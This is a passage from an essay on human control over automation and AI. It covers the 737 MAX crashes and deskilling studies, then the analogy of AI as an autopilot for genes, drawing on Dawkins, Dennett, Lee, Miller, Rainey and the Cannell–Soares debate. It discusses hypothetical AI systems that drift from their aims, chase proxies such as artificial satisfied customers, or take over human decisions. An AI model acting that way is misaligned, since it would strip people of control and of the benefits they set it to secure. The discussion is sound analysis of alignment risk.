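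The pilots did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of the flight manual and their training. Pulling back on the control column normally interrupts automatic nose-down movement of the tail, but it did not interrupt MCAS, although a pair of cutout switches would have. The crew of the aircraft's previous flight had faced the same fault, used those switches and landed safely. They took three minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem, whereas Boeing's safety analysis had assumed that pilots would respond within about three seconds. Their report did not mention the switches, so the next crew did not learn about them from it.

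An Indonesian investigator quoted in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* said that the crash had nine contributing factors and would not have happened if any one of them had been absent.

The second MAX to crash, an Ethiopian Airlines plane, came down six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The NTSB, the US transport safety board, found that something, most likely a bird, had knocked off part of a sensor. Airlines knew about MCAS before the crash. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, regulators had ordered them to give pilots Boeing's written instructions for dealing with it, but had not required formal training.

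Investigators disagree about why this crew did not recover. Ethiopia's final report gives the activation of MCAS as the sole probable cause, according to the flight-tracking service Flightradar24. The NTSB argued that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures in place at the time. Both may be right, since a procedure can be adequate in principle and still be too hard to carry out for pilots who have only read about it.

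These crashes show that people can have one part of effective control over an automated system and lack another. The Lion Air crew had the means to stop MCAS within reach but didn't know what they needed to stop. The crashes don't show how often people fail to control the automation they supervise, because investigators write long reports about the flights that end badly.

### Do people lose skills when AI does the work?

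Medicine offers a more direct test of whether skills fade, because clinics count what doctors find. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics. At the end of 2021, they introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the system was on.

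The main comparison is between 795 colonoscopies from the three months or so before the clinics introduced AI and 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of the examinations before AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent of those after. The fall was 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

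Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over an average of 27 years, and other things changed as well. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the gastroenterologist Margaret Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study has no figures for how long the doctors spent looking, which could make a large difference. She also suspects that differences between the two groups of patients remain after the statistical adjustments. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

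Another figure is hard to explain by lost skill alone. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, less than before they had any AI, though the difference could be chance. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which AI raised the detection rate from 36.7 to 44.7 per cent. If AI helped the Polish doctors at all, they should have beaten their old rate, unless something else had changed, such as the patients or the workload, or they had come to rely on AI so heavily that they looked less carefully even when it was on. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whom it had already made worse. That is possible, but their study cannot confirm it or rule it out.

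*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that doctors lose skills in this way. The evidence from other professions is also limited. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes research on accountants who had used non-AI automated software for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

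The same article reports a randomised trial by Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The trial covered a single task and tested what people failed to learn rather than what they forgot, but the AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in the code, which is the skill that a supervisor of AI most needs.

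It may not matter if people lose a skill they will never need again. A clinic whose AI finds more cancers could reasonably accept that its doctors have become worse at finding them alone. But one expert told the Science Media Centre that people often expect a human to oversee the AI's decisions, and that oversight suffers if the experts put in less effort because the AI is there.

### Where the comparison breaks down

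The automation in these accidents had narrow tasks. An altitude hold has a target in feet, an instrument that measures how far the aircraft is from it and a few ways to correct the difference, and people decided all of this in advance. An airline that tells an AI agent to "make our flights more punctual" leaves most of these choices to the agent. The agent could add slack to the timetable, stop holding connections for late passengers, drop routes with bad weather or shorten the checks between flights. It has to choose among these intermediate goals, and it may also have to decide what counts as punctual. Adding 20 minutes to every scheduled journey would improve the punctuality figures, but passengers would not arrive any sooner.

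The airline has still chosen the purpose, but each of these options burdens different people. The AI may end up choosing among them, as with the prime minister's hospital waits.

A defender of the comparison could reply that the airline should write a better instruction that forbids skipping checks and sets how long to hold a connection. This would help, and human managers work under similar instructions. But much of a capable agent's value lies in handling situations that nobody thought to list, so the airline gains less from having the agent as it spells out more of what to do.

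A loosely worded aim weakens the argument that skill gives no authority. When a pilot selects an altitude for the autopilot to hold, that number separates the purpose from the work of achieving it. But if the aim is loosely worded, being good at the task includes being good at choosing intermediate goals. A more skilful agent therefore takes over more of what people used to call deciding, even if it never questions the aim and nobody gives it new authority. The version of the comparison that treats brains as autopilots for genes starts from this looser kind of steering.

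### What a pilot would need

Bainbridge recommended that when operators must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and criteria they can follow, at a speed they can follow, even if this is not the most efficient way to do the job. An AI agent for the airline might have to list its intermediate goals and wait for a person to approve the important ones. A manager might consider ten of these a day, but if the agent produced a thousand, she would sign them without reading them. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a blog post about office work, compares the people companies assign to monitor AI agents with the plant operators Bainbridge described.

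The manager would also need measurements that did not depend on the agent. Boeing changed MCAS so that it activates only if two sensors agree, and only once in response to a false reading, and so that pilots can always override it with the control column. The airline could likewise compare door-to-door journey times with last year's, which would reveal the timetable trick.

Stopping the agent is a separate problem. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown when it is simple and cheap, but an aircraft in flight has to be kept stable. An agent that runs an airline's schedule is more like the aircraft, because if the manager switches it off at noon, planes and crews will be in the wrong places by evening unless somebody can take over.

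Operators have to practise if they are to take over when automation fails. Bainbridge suggests a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, if that sounds laughable, time in a simulator. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so the training has to teach general strategies as well as set responses. She adds that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. The expense is also hardest to justify for these systems, since staff would be practising for a failure that none of them has seen.

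Even well-trained staff would face Bainbridge's question. If the computer makes the decisions because human judgement is not good enough, it is hard to see on what basis a person should overrule it. Sometimes people can judge the computer by its results. A pilot can tell whether the aircraft has arrived in Paris, and an airline can find out by the end of the month whether its passengers were late. But a government that asks an AI to secure the country's long-term prosperity might wait twenty years to learn whether the AI had decided well, and by then many of the officials who once did the work would have retired.

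## The idea that AI is an autopilot for human genes

According to one argument, AI is an autopilot for human genes, because genes built brains to steer for them and brains are now building AI to steer for brains. Genes can't redirect an animal's brain at any moment, as a pilot can redirect an autopilot, because they affect behaviour mainly by building the animal's body, which takes weeks or months. Even so, brains tend to steer animals towards food, safety and mates, all of which help genes to spread.

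The argument starts from the gene's-eye view of evolution, which treats genes as the beneficiaries and bodies as their means of copying themselves. Genes do not want anything, so "genes built brains to steer for them" is shorthand for saying that genes that happened to produce good steering left more copies than others.

Some people infer from this chain that AI won't change who holds power, because it will serve humans, who already serve their genes. Others infer that humans will end up like genes, benefiting from decisions they have no part in.

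### How genes steer without being present

The biologist Richard Dawkins described the first link of the chain in "The Gene Machine", a chapter of *The Selfish Gene* (1976). He calls the body, including the brain, a survival machine that genes build and that carries them. Genes work by controlling which proteins cells make, and building an embryo that way takes months. A mouse has a fraction of a second to react to an owl overhead. Genes can't respond that quickly, so any influence they have on the mouse's reaction must already be built into its nervous system.

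Dawkins compares this with *A for Andromeda*, a science-fiction story by Fred Hoyle and John Elliot. A civilisation 200 light years away wants to extend its influence to Earth. It cannot easily travel here, and a question and answer by radio would take 400 years, so it broadcasts instructions for building and programming a computer. People on Earth build the computer, which tries to take over the world. Its designers will not learn that it exists for another two centuries and cannot tell it what to do next. The original program therefore has to cover everything they want from it and be flexible enough to deal with whatever the computer finds on Earth.

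Similarly, genes cannot in practice supply a fixed response for every situation, because there are too many situations. Dawkins describes two ways around this. One is learning. Genes determine which experiences feel good, such as a sweet taste, and the animal learns to repeat whatever led to them. Sweetness is then a proxy for nutrition, a goal that usually but not always leads to the real one. The other is simulation, which lets an animal imagine a jump and predict a fall without having to make the jump.

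Dawkins called genes the policy-makers and brains the executives, but said that brains took over more and more of the policy as they developed. He thought the logical end of this trend, which no species has reached, would be for genes to give the brain a single instruction: "do whatever you think best to keep us alive". Genes would still set the brain's goal, but the brain would make all the other decisions.

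The second link is like the first, except that people are now the ones who are too slow. Nobody can read a thousand documents in a minute or react to a price within a millisecond, so people build software that can. At first they wrote out each rule, as engineers do for an altitude hold. Later they trained systems that learn from rewards. Now they give an AI agent a general goal and let it work out how to achieve it. When an airline tells its agent to "make our flights more punctual", it is already partway to giving Dawkins's single instruction.

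The Andromedans had to give up control because they were too far away, but people can talk to an AI system while it works and change its instructions halfway through a task. People hand over control because the system is faster or better than they are, and because they would rather spend their time on something other than checking its work. They could take back some of that control if they accepted slower or worse results and spent more time checking, at least while they still understood what the system was doing.

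### What the maker gives up

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, imagines someone who wants to see the 25th century. The only way is to sleep until 2401 in a refrigerated capsule, which needs energy and protection for more than four hundred years. The sleeper cannot count on distant descendants to take an interest. One option is to install the capsule at a well-supplied site, but then it cannot move if somebody decides to build a motorway there. The other is to put it inside a giant robot that can look for energy and get out of danger. Dennett notes that these are roughly the strategies of plants and animals.

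A sleeper cannot steer, so the robot has to make its own plans. If the idea catches on, the robot will meet others protecting other sleepers and competing for the same fuel, and it will need a way to judge when to cooperate with them. It also has to derive lesser goals from its ultimate goal of preserving the sleeper, and these may lead it into projects lasting a century. Dennett accepts that some of these projects may be ill-advised however well the sleeper designs the robot. Another robot might even persuade it to put some other mission first, leading it to act against the sleeper's purposes or destroy itself.

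The sleeper has chosen the aim and stands to benefit, but the robot makes every decision for four centuries. The sleeper also cannot revise the aim during that time, just as the dead grandmother cannot revise her trust.

Dennett himself was arguing against the view, held by some philosophers, that a machine's internal states mean something only because of its makers' purposes, whereas human thoughts have meaning in their own right. The sleeper's robot would plan, learn from its errors and report on its own internal states. Dennett argues that if those states still have only borrowed meaning because somebody built the robot for a purpose, then so do human thoughts, because natural selection designed people as survival machines for genes. He readily accepts this conclusion, but adds that people can use the intelligence their genes gave them to learn to ignore the purpose for which they exist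 and choose a highest good of their own.

This makes the thought experiment awkward for anyone who finds the chain reassuring. If people can start out as instruments and still acquire other aims, building AI to serve people does not guarantee that it always will.

The purpose of a device can also change while the device stays the same. Dennett's example is a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. For years, Panama's quarter-balboa coin was the same size and weight as a quarter, so the machine would accept that too. Suppose the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi franchise chooses the machine because it accepts quarter-balboas. The unaltered machine is now a quarter-balboa detector, and an American quarter counts as a fake. By the same reasoning, a government could select a model that a company had built to answer customers' questions because it is good at spotting dissidents. The model's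 purpose would then depend on the government, whatever its builders had intended.

Dennett points out one large difference between the robot and a living body. The robot had a designer who looked ahead, whereas genes "cannot reason or represent or figure out anything". Natural selection designs living bodies without foresight, and genes merely benefit.

### What keeps the brain working for the genes

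The neuroscientist Daeyeol Lee describes genes as a principal and the brain as their agent. The Next Web's *AI must have its own goals to be truly intelligent* (2021), a review of his book *Birth of Intelligence*, explains this comparison. In bacteria and plants, genes determine the response directly, as when a plant turns towards the light. An animal with a brain can also learn during its lifetime, so it can cope with changes that come too quickly for evolution. But its genes lose some of their control over what it does, and the animal may pursue rewards that do nothing for them, as in addiction.

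Employers have a similar problem with staff they cannot watch. A company may pay its salespeople a commission, for example, which gives them a reason to find buyers in ways the company never thought of. In the Johns Hopkins Medicine interview *What Is Intelligence?* (2020), Lee says that principal-agent theory can explain why learning emerged as a solution to the conflict of interest between the brain and the genes.

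Lee argues that the brain remains an agent of its genes because it cannot copy itself. Evolution eliminates brains that behave in ways that stop their genes from replicating. He applies the same test to AI. He writes that "humans will remain the principal" as long as computers do not physically reproduce, and that machines will only be surrogates of human intelligence. He is not troubled that AI beats people at particular tasks, since it would be useless otherwise. He argues that brains, too, were a solution for genes and not a threat to them.

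In his review, Ben Dickson adds a picture close to the autopilot idea. He describes genetic evolution as a slow outer loop and learning as a faster loop inside it. AI is a third loop, which runs faster still but stays within limits set by the other two.

Part of Lee's case rests on his definition of intelligence as the ability of life to solve complex problems for the sake of its own replication. He concludes that superintelligence is either impossible or very distant. His definition counts a bacterium as intelligent but not an AI system that beats the world's best Go players. Lee can define the word this way, but calling a system a surrogate does not show that people will be able to control it.

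His point about reproduction is stronger. AI systems need people to make chips, run power stations and replace broken parts. But they could need people without obeying them. Armies have often ruled the farmers they depended on for food. An AI system that depended on human workers would have a reason to keep them alive and working, but it might still decide what they worked on. It would then be in what Bales calls the Goldilocks zone.

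The discipline that Lee describes also works only because a brain and its genes share a body. When a brain steers an animal off a cliff, the animal's genes die with it, so brains of that kind become rarer. An AI system does not share its user's fate. If a chatbot gives a man advice that ruins him, the same model goes on advising millions of other people. Its developer will probably keep it in service as long as customers pay for it and it passes its tests. This gives users some protection because it favours models that people like, but people can like a model that is bad for them.

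Physical reproduction may be the wrong thing to watch, because a developer with spare computers can turn one copy of a model into thousands without building anything. Lee thinks we would know if machines had begun to reproduce because they would outcompete humans for energy and other resources, but that warning would come very late. He does worry about a nearer danger, that the people who control AI will abuse it and that its benefits will widen existing inequalities. Those who compare AI to the printing press share this worry.

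### Humans in the position of genes

Lee treats the relation between genes and brains as evidence that humans will stay in charge, but the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller sees it as a warning. In 2023 he argued that humans will be to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person, roughly what genes are to brains. DNA is slow and stupid compared with the nervous system it builds, and it cannot perceive its surroundings. Humans might look much the same beside a superintelligent AI.

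Yet brains on the whole came to pursue things that helped genes. Miller regards this as the result of evolution solving an alignment problem, which became pressing about 540 million years ago, when animals began to evolve better eyes, larger brains and more complicated ways of moving. A brain that learns needs some signal of success, but events in the sea don't come labelled as good or bad for genes. If an animal's brain treats swimming towards large creatures with sharp teeth as a reward, the animal will get better at it until something eats it. An animal whose brain treats the markings of a fertile mate as something to avoid may live a long time but leave no young.

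Miller uses a simulation from Ackley and Littman's *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1992) to show how evolution can deal with this. Simulated creatures live in a simple world of food, obstacles and carnivores, and can see only a little of it. Each creature has two neural networks. The action network turns what the creature sees into a movement, and the evaluation network turns it into a score for how well things are going. The creature gets no scores from the world itself. Genes set the initial connection strengths in both networks. Learning then changes those in the action network, but those in the evaluation network stay fixed for life.

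For example, suppose a creature's evaluation network gives +1 for being close to a carnivore and −1 for being close to food. Whenever the creature happens to move towards a carnivore, its score rises, and learning makes it more likely to repeat the move. The faster it learns, the sooner it is likely to die. A creature with the two signs reversed learns to feed and avoid carnivores, so it is more likely to leave offspring that inherit its evaluation network.

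In the first generations, nearly all the evaluation networks reward stupid things. Over many generations, selection leaves the ones whose scores roughly match what keeps a creature alive, and learning can then produce good behaviour quickly within one life. *Learning and evolution* cites this work and later experiments for the idea that evolution may be able to turn sensory information into reward signals that an organism generates itself.

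The simulation separates what a creature pursues from how well it pursues it, and learning improves only how well. Better learning therefore helps the genes if the evaluation network is sound, but is disastrous for them if it is not. Miller thinks the example matters for AI for this reason.

Miller's view of brains also counts against the endpoint that Dawkins imagined. He doubts that a brain with one general instruction to spread its genes would do well, even with plenty of computing power. The results would come too late to learn from. An animal that has chosen a poor mate may have to wait years to see how its young turn out, and many invertebrates die before their young appear. Rivals could manipulate such a brain, and the animal might satisfy the instruction in ways that did nothing for its genes. Evolution has instead produced a large collection of specific motives, such as hunger, fear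 and an aversion to mating with close relatives, and these often conflict. Miller therefore distrusts proposals to align AI by giving it a single master goal. He suggests, for example, treating a robot's care for children and its willingness to share electricity as separate problems.

He also warns against taking comfort from how well brains seem to serve genes today. The animals we see descend from the ones that succeeded. Miller puts the number that failed and left no descendants in the quadrillions. Humans do not have hundreds of millions of years to get AI right, or quadrillions of lives to lose in the process.

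The comparison slightly understates engineers' control. Natural selection cannot inspect a brain or try out a change before an animal has to live with it, whereas developers can test a model, compare it with earlier versions and retrain it before release. Dennett's point about foresight favors people here. But a harmful mutation starts in one animal, while a fault in a widely used AI model would be present in every copy at once.

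A brain that fails badly enough dies out together with its genes. Miller thinks that AI systems that let humans go extinct would eventually die out too, unless they had first become self-sufficient, meaning able to keep themselves supplied with chips, power and repairs without human labour. Until then, capable AI systems would have a reason to keep humans alive, but this wouldn't give them a reason to let humans decide anything.

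### Who is at the top of the chain

This idea is reassuring because it implies that humans were never at the top and so have nothing to lose. On this view, their brains have always worked for their genes, and AI only adds another layer underneath, just as an employee who hires an assistant does not displace the owner of the firm. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Will Serve Humans, Not Enslave Them* puts the part about AI bluntly in its subtitle: "AI will serve our species, not control it".

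In this argument, genes are at the "top" only as the beneficiary. Brains make the choices from moment to moment, so genes are not the decider. Genes are not clearly the aim-setter either, because a gene cannot represent an aim, let alone choose between two. Dennett's description is therefore more accurate than Dawkins's word "policy-makers", which suggests that genes do set aims. Natural selection shaped what brains pursue, but it had no aim in doing so.

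Genes remain the ultimate beneficiaries however people treat one another. Slaves and slave-owners both carried them, as do people in every dictatorship and democracy. Because this is true of every society, we can't use it to work out who has power in any of them. If a prime minister signs whatever her AI advisers recommend, it should not reassure her that her genes were always the ultimate beneficiaries.

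The argument also depends on AI serving genes. That does not follow from AI serving people, even if brains on the whole serve genes. If a couple asked an AI system to help them avoid having children, the system would serve them well by doing so, without helping to pass on their genes.

Quillette's *AIs will be our mind children* (2023) avoids this problem by using "genes" more broadly. AIs that help to build better AIs will tend to pass on some of their own features, and in that sense they will "pass on your genes" and count as your descendants. The essay compares the fear of AI with a fear of letting people leave Earth because the much larger population of space might one day dominate those who stayed. It argues that before any space people exist, evolution cannot make anyone hostile to one kind of descendant on behalf of another. It accepts that taking sides might make sense once both groups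 exist. But AI systems already exist, so this exception may already apply. A parent can also regard her children as her own and still object if they take over her bank account while she is alive.

Another difficulty is that the chain has no obvious top. The biologist Patrick Bateson joked that if we can see a bird as its genes' way of making more genes, we can equally see it as a nest's way of making another nest. In *Is AI a tool or are you?*, the pseudonymous writer Hilarius Bookbinder takes the joke seriously and applies it to AI. People supply the training data, write the code and choose which models to use, and their choices shape the next generation of models, so we can also see humans as AI's way of making more AI.

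Dawkins replied to Bateson in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982) that nests do not pass on their accidents. If a bird happens to weave a pine needle into its nest instead of the usual grass, later generations of nests will not contain pine needles as a result. This reply works less well for AI than for nests. Developers can copy a model exactly, and they train new models partly on the output of old ones, so an accidental quirk in one model can turn up in its successors. An AI model is therefore a better candidate than a nest for being a beneficiary of the process that produces it, whether or not it wants to be one.

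The less comfortable conclusion is that humans would take the place that genes occupy now, which would put the whole species in the prime minister's situation. AI would make all the decisions for people's benefit, and people would have about as much say in events as a gene has in its carrier's choice of career. Humans would have set the aim, at least at the beginning.

The comparison is too pessimistic in one way. People can notice and correct an AI system's mistakes while it is running, provided they can follow enough of what it is doing, whereas genes cannot do this for a brain. People might therefore continue to set aims in a way that genes never could, and how much power they kept would depend on how detailed those aims were.

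In another way, the comparison is too optimistic, because it assumes that humans would keep benefiting. Genes benefit from brains because evolution kept removing brains that failed to spread them. If people stopped making decisions and nothing removed the AI systems that failed people, people would be relying on having given those systems the right aims at the start. The sleeper in Dennett's capsule relies on the same thing, and the robot may have adopted a different aim by 2401.

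### When a tool becomes part of an individual

In both conclusions, humans and AI remain separate. Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, consider a third outcome, in which the two become parts of a single individual and natural selection acts on the whole. Evolution has produced such mergers before. Genes joined to form chromosomes, and single cells joined to form many-celled bodies. The complex cell from which all animals and plants descend began as an association between two microbes.

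Working closely together would not be enough for a human and an AI system to qualify. Such combinations would have to differ from one another, produce new combinations that resembled them, and produce more or fewer of these because of their differences. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, uses this test to separate tools from parts. A beaver's dam may outlast its builder and affect the next generation, but it remains part of the surroundings. A tool would become part of an individual only if parents passed it on to their offspring as reliably as they pass on everything else that shapes the offspring's development.

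It might take surprisingly little for natural selection to act on people and their AI together. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, imagines a law that requires everyone to have an AI device and parents to copy its contents onto their children's devices. If some families' devices give better advice about health or choosing a partner, and those families have more children as a result, selection acts on the pair, because the children inherit the genes and the device's contents together. Rainey answers the objection that a hammer can also affect its owner's prospects by arguing that a hammer has almost no capacity to learn from its owner and respond. AI can do so quickly, which would let people and AI come to depend on each other much faster.

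Rainey reports an experiment showing that an outside rule can hold a partnership together. His colleagues mixed two strains of bacteria that differed only in whether they glowed red or green, and put the mixtures into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they chose 30 of the mixtures, moved two samples of each to fresh wells and discarded the rest. When they chose at random, the green strain, which grew faster, had taken over every mixture after 35 rounds. When they chose the mixtures closest to an even balance of red and green, which look yellow, the mixtures remained yellow. Based on theoretical models and not on this experiment, Rainey expects that with longer selection the partners would evolve to depend on each other and would no longer need the rule.

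The length of human generations is a serious obstacle to the same process in people. The 35 rounds took 70 days, but 35 human generations would take about a thousand years, and AI companies replace their models within months. Children also do not inherit their parents' AI in any strong sense at present. A teenager in 2026 mostly uses the same few models as her classmates, although Rainey points to the phones, apps and subscriptions that families pass down. So there is little variation between human-AI pairs for selection to act on, and little of it passes from parent to child.

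The 2026 paper considers two other routes. In one, large AI systems run much of society without reproducing, which is roughly how Rainey classes current language models. These systems could change which people have children, but would not form a line of descent with them. In the other, AI systems make varied copies of themselves, evolve as separate lineages and then enter partnerships with humans. The interests of humans and AI systems might then diverge, as those of an animal and the microbes living in it can.

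Rainey also describes how something that arises inside a lineage can escape it. Some cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish spread from one animal to another. They began as an animal's own cells and now evolve independently, harming the animals they live in. This counts against the simplest version of the autopilot idea, because the cancers came from bodies that genes built but do not serve those bodies.

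Companies could provide a faster route. Businesses compete, but they do not ordinarily reproduce. Rainey suggests that this could change if a company put its routines, knowledge and training methods into an AI system. Somebody could copy the system into a new setting, where it would recruit new people and form a company much like the first. Competition would then favour the companies that copied themselves most reliably, and they would tend to select, train and keep people who went along with the AI's decisions. This process would not have to wait for new human generations, so it is the version most relevant to who holds power in the coming decades, but it is still speculation. In *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, Schönfeldt discusses replicating organisations but notes that it remains unclear how humans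 and replicating AI lineages could become subject to this kind of evolution.

According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), Rainey and Hochberg see early signs of a merger in AI's influence on whom people marry and what jobs they get, and in people's growing reliance on it for memory and decisions. These are signs of dependence, which is only part of what the test requires, and they are not evidence of inheritance. A later release from the institute, *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), stresses that Rainey's new paper does not predict that a merger will happen.

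If such a merger did happen, the parts might have very unequal roles. When the two microbes formed the complex cell, one gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell. The other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. In the merger that Rainey and Hochberg imagine, humans could provide reproduction and energy while AI handled the information. Rainey warns that humans might end up like the mitochondrion, and that having created AI would not protect them, since selection would act on the merged whole regardless of which part came first.

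The decider would then be AI, or whichever part did the regulating. The beneficiary would be the combined lineage, and there need not be an aim-setter at all. Hochberg calls such a change "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because in many earlier transitions the parts lost their autonomy and more complex and stable forms of life resulted. That describes the whole cell fairly well. Mitochondria have also done well in number of copies, since nearly every animal cell contains them. But humans have wishes, which a merger would not necessarily remove. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, points out that a human-AI combination could have some of the properties of an evolutionary individual without being a single mind. The people inside it could still want things that it did not pursue, and know that they could not change its course.

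## Whether brains still serve the genes that built them, and what this says about AI

The comparison between AI and the brains that genes built is reassuring only if those brains still serve their genes. People who agree on most of the biology disagree about whether brains do. There are about eight billion humans, which looks like a success for human genes, yet many people use contraception and have far fewer children than they could.

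### The case that evolution succeeded

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, makes the optimistic case in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. He was answering Nate Soares, an AI researcher who expects a leap in an AI's abilities to reveal that its alignment was shallow. Soares argues from human evolution that natural selection shaped apes to spread their genes, but once their descendants were clever enough to reason about this, they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

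Cannell thinks Soares is criticising a detail of the design and ignoring the score. He gives a typical great ape species a score of 1, for mild success, and says humans score more than four orders of magnitude higher, or over 10,000. Population figures support him, since there are eight billion people and every other great ape species has fewer than 800,000 members, a ratio of more than 10,000. Cannell says that if AI did as well by humans as human brains have done by human genes, the result would match our wildest dreams.

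Cannell isn't troubled that few people consciously try to spread their genes. Like Miller, he thinks a brain with that single aim would probably have been a bad design. He adds that people have many motives, so when one fails in some individuals, others still work. Some people, such as the nobles of earlier centuries who talked of bloodlines, do seem to care about their lineage. If the other motives failed too often, Cannell expects that the genes behind this concern for lineage would become more common.

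He also argues that if clever brains tended to abandon their genes, archaeologists should have found traces of species that became intelligent, lost interest in reproducing and died out, such as the ruins of dinosaur cities. This argument is weaker than it looks, because no other species has left cities. Humans are the only known case, and nobody would be discussing that case if it had already ended in extinction. The missing ruins suggest that this kind of intelligence is rare, but they provide little evidence about how it usually turns out.

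### What natural selection favours

Commenters on Cannell's essay objected that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to the alternatives in the same population, rather than genes that are simply numerous.

One of them, writing as TekhneMakre, gives an example of a gene that spreads through a species while reducing its numbers. Animals that carry gene A leave slightly more young than animals that don't, but every copy of A slightly reduces the number of young that all members of the species leave. Gene B does the reverse, holding back its carriers a little and helping everyone. Carriers of A always leave more young than their neighbours, so A spreads until every animal has it, even if the species then dies out. B disappears, although it would have made the species flourish.

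People serve their genes badly, if the standard is how common those genes become relative to others. Most people know they could have more children than they do, and choose not to.

Cannell replies that selection also acts between groups and between species, and that his argument works with any measure on which humans are not a failure. His critic answers that selection within a population has a much stronger effect. If we define the target of a search as whatever extreme result it produced, every search will count as successful.

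The critic explains better how selection works. But Cannell was asking about disaster, and he has a point there. What people most fear from AI is extinction, and human brains have not made human genes extinct so far.

Cannell's score is less useful for questions about power. Another commenter proposed measuring a species' success by its total body mass, and noted that only cattle beat humans on this measure, because people breed them for food. Farming has spread the genes of cattle, but the cattle do not decide anything. If AI systems kept humans numerous and well fed, as people keep cattle, his score would be high even though people would have lost control of their future.

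### Wanting children without wanting copies of DNA

In *A lot of people want kids*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book on the dangers of superintelligence, Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky accept that many people want children but deny that this amounts to wanting copies of their genes. People compete much harder for promotions and places at famous universities than for chances to donate to sperm or egg banks, which have to pay their donors. Most tyrants in history could have fathered thousands of children but did not try.

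Yudkowsky and Soares then imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery. The child keeps the same personality, becomes immune to every illness and lives much longer. They expect that some parents would hold out at first, but that nearly all would accept the treatment once it was cheap and proven. The parents would keep everything they love about having a family, but the child would no longer carry their genes.

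This is a prediction about a treatment that does not exist, and some present behaviour is evidence against it. Couples go through years of fertility treatment to have a child who is genetically theirs. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a few people may care about their genes for their own sake, though they suspect that some of these people mainly enjoy beating the competition. The thought experiment still makes it plausible that most parents pass on their genes as a by-product of getting something else they want.

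On this view, children, sex and love are proxies for genetic fitness, as sweetness is for nutrition. They reliably led to copies of genes as long as people could not have one without the other. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that an AI system might care about kindness only the way people care about genetic fitness. Such a system would eventually invent a way to get what it values without kindness, much as birth control lets people have sex without passing on their genes. For example, a system that had learned to value satisfied customers might prefer to create artificial customers who are always satisfied.

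Cannell points out that something like the condom has existed for at least 5,000 years, so knowing about contraception was not enough to stop people from reproducing. Birth rates have changed much more in recent decades. Figures in If Anyone Builds It show that births per woman fell in every region of the world between 1950 and 2023, and in the most industrialised regions they went from roughly three or four to two or fewer. Contraception made this easier, but parents also had less reason to have many children once most children survived. While births fell only in step with child deaths, nearly as many children survived to pass on their parents' genes, but once births fall below the replacement rate, each generation is smaller than the last.

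### Five generations at 1.4 births per woman

The replacement rate is about 2.1 births per woman. Two children replace their parents, and the extra tenth makes up for children who die young and for the slight excess of boys at birth. If women have 1.4 children on average, each generation is two thirds the size of the one before (1.4 ÷ 2.1). A generation of 1,000 people has 667 children, 444 grandchildren and 296 great-grandchildren. After five generations, or 150 years at thirty years per generation, there are 132.

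The calculation leaves out migration. It tracks the size of each generation rather than the whole population, which shrinks more slowly because several generations are alive at once. It also assumes that the rate will stay at 1.4, and no one can know whether it will.

The most important omission for the dispute about genes is that people differ in how much they want children. Suppose 100 of the original 1,000 people belong to families that have three children per woman, and the other 900 to families that have about 1.22, which keeps the average at 1.4. Suppose also that all children grow up to have as many children as their parents' group did. The total falls to 469 after three generations and then starts to rise. After five generations there are 655 people, five times as many as in the simpler calculation, and 595 of them descend from the original 100.

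One commenter on Cannell's essay makes this argument in words, saying that groups that stop reproducing disappear and others inherit the world, so natural selection corrects its errors. The argument's weak point is that it assumes children copy their parents. If they reliably did, births per woman could not have halved in many countries within a lifetime. Another commenter replies that culture now changes faster than selection can act, and that communities with large families are as open to outside influence as everyone else. Both may be right on different timescales. Selection for wanting children could prevail over many centuries if nothing else changed, but much else is likely to change.

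Even if selection does eventually overcome the preference for small families, it will do so by replacing the people who hold that preference with the descendants of people who didn't, rather than by changing anyone's mind. This kind of correction happens over generations, and humans would have far less time to correct an AI system that had started to pursue the wrong thing.

### What engineers can do that genes cannot

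Humans can correct AI more directly than genes can correct brains, by testing and retraining it. This is the best reason to expect AI to serve people more faithfully than people serve their genes, but such correction depends on how much the developer can see.

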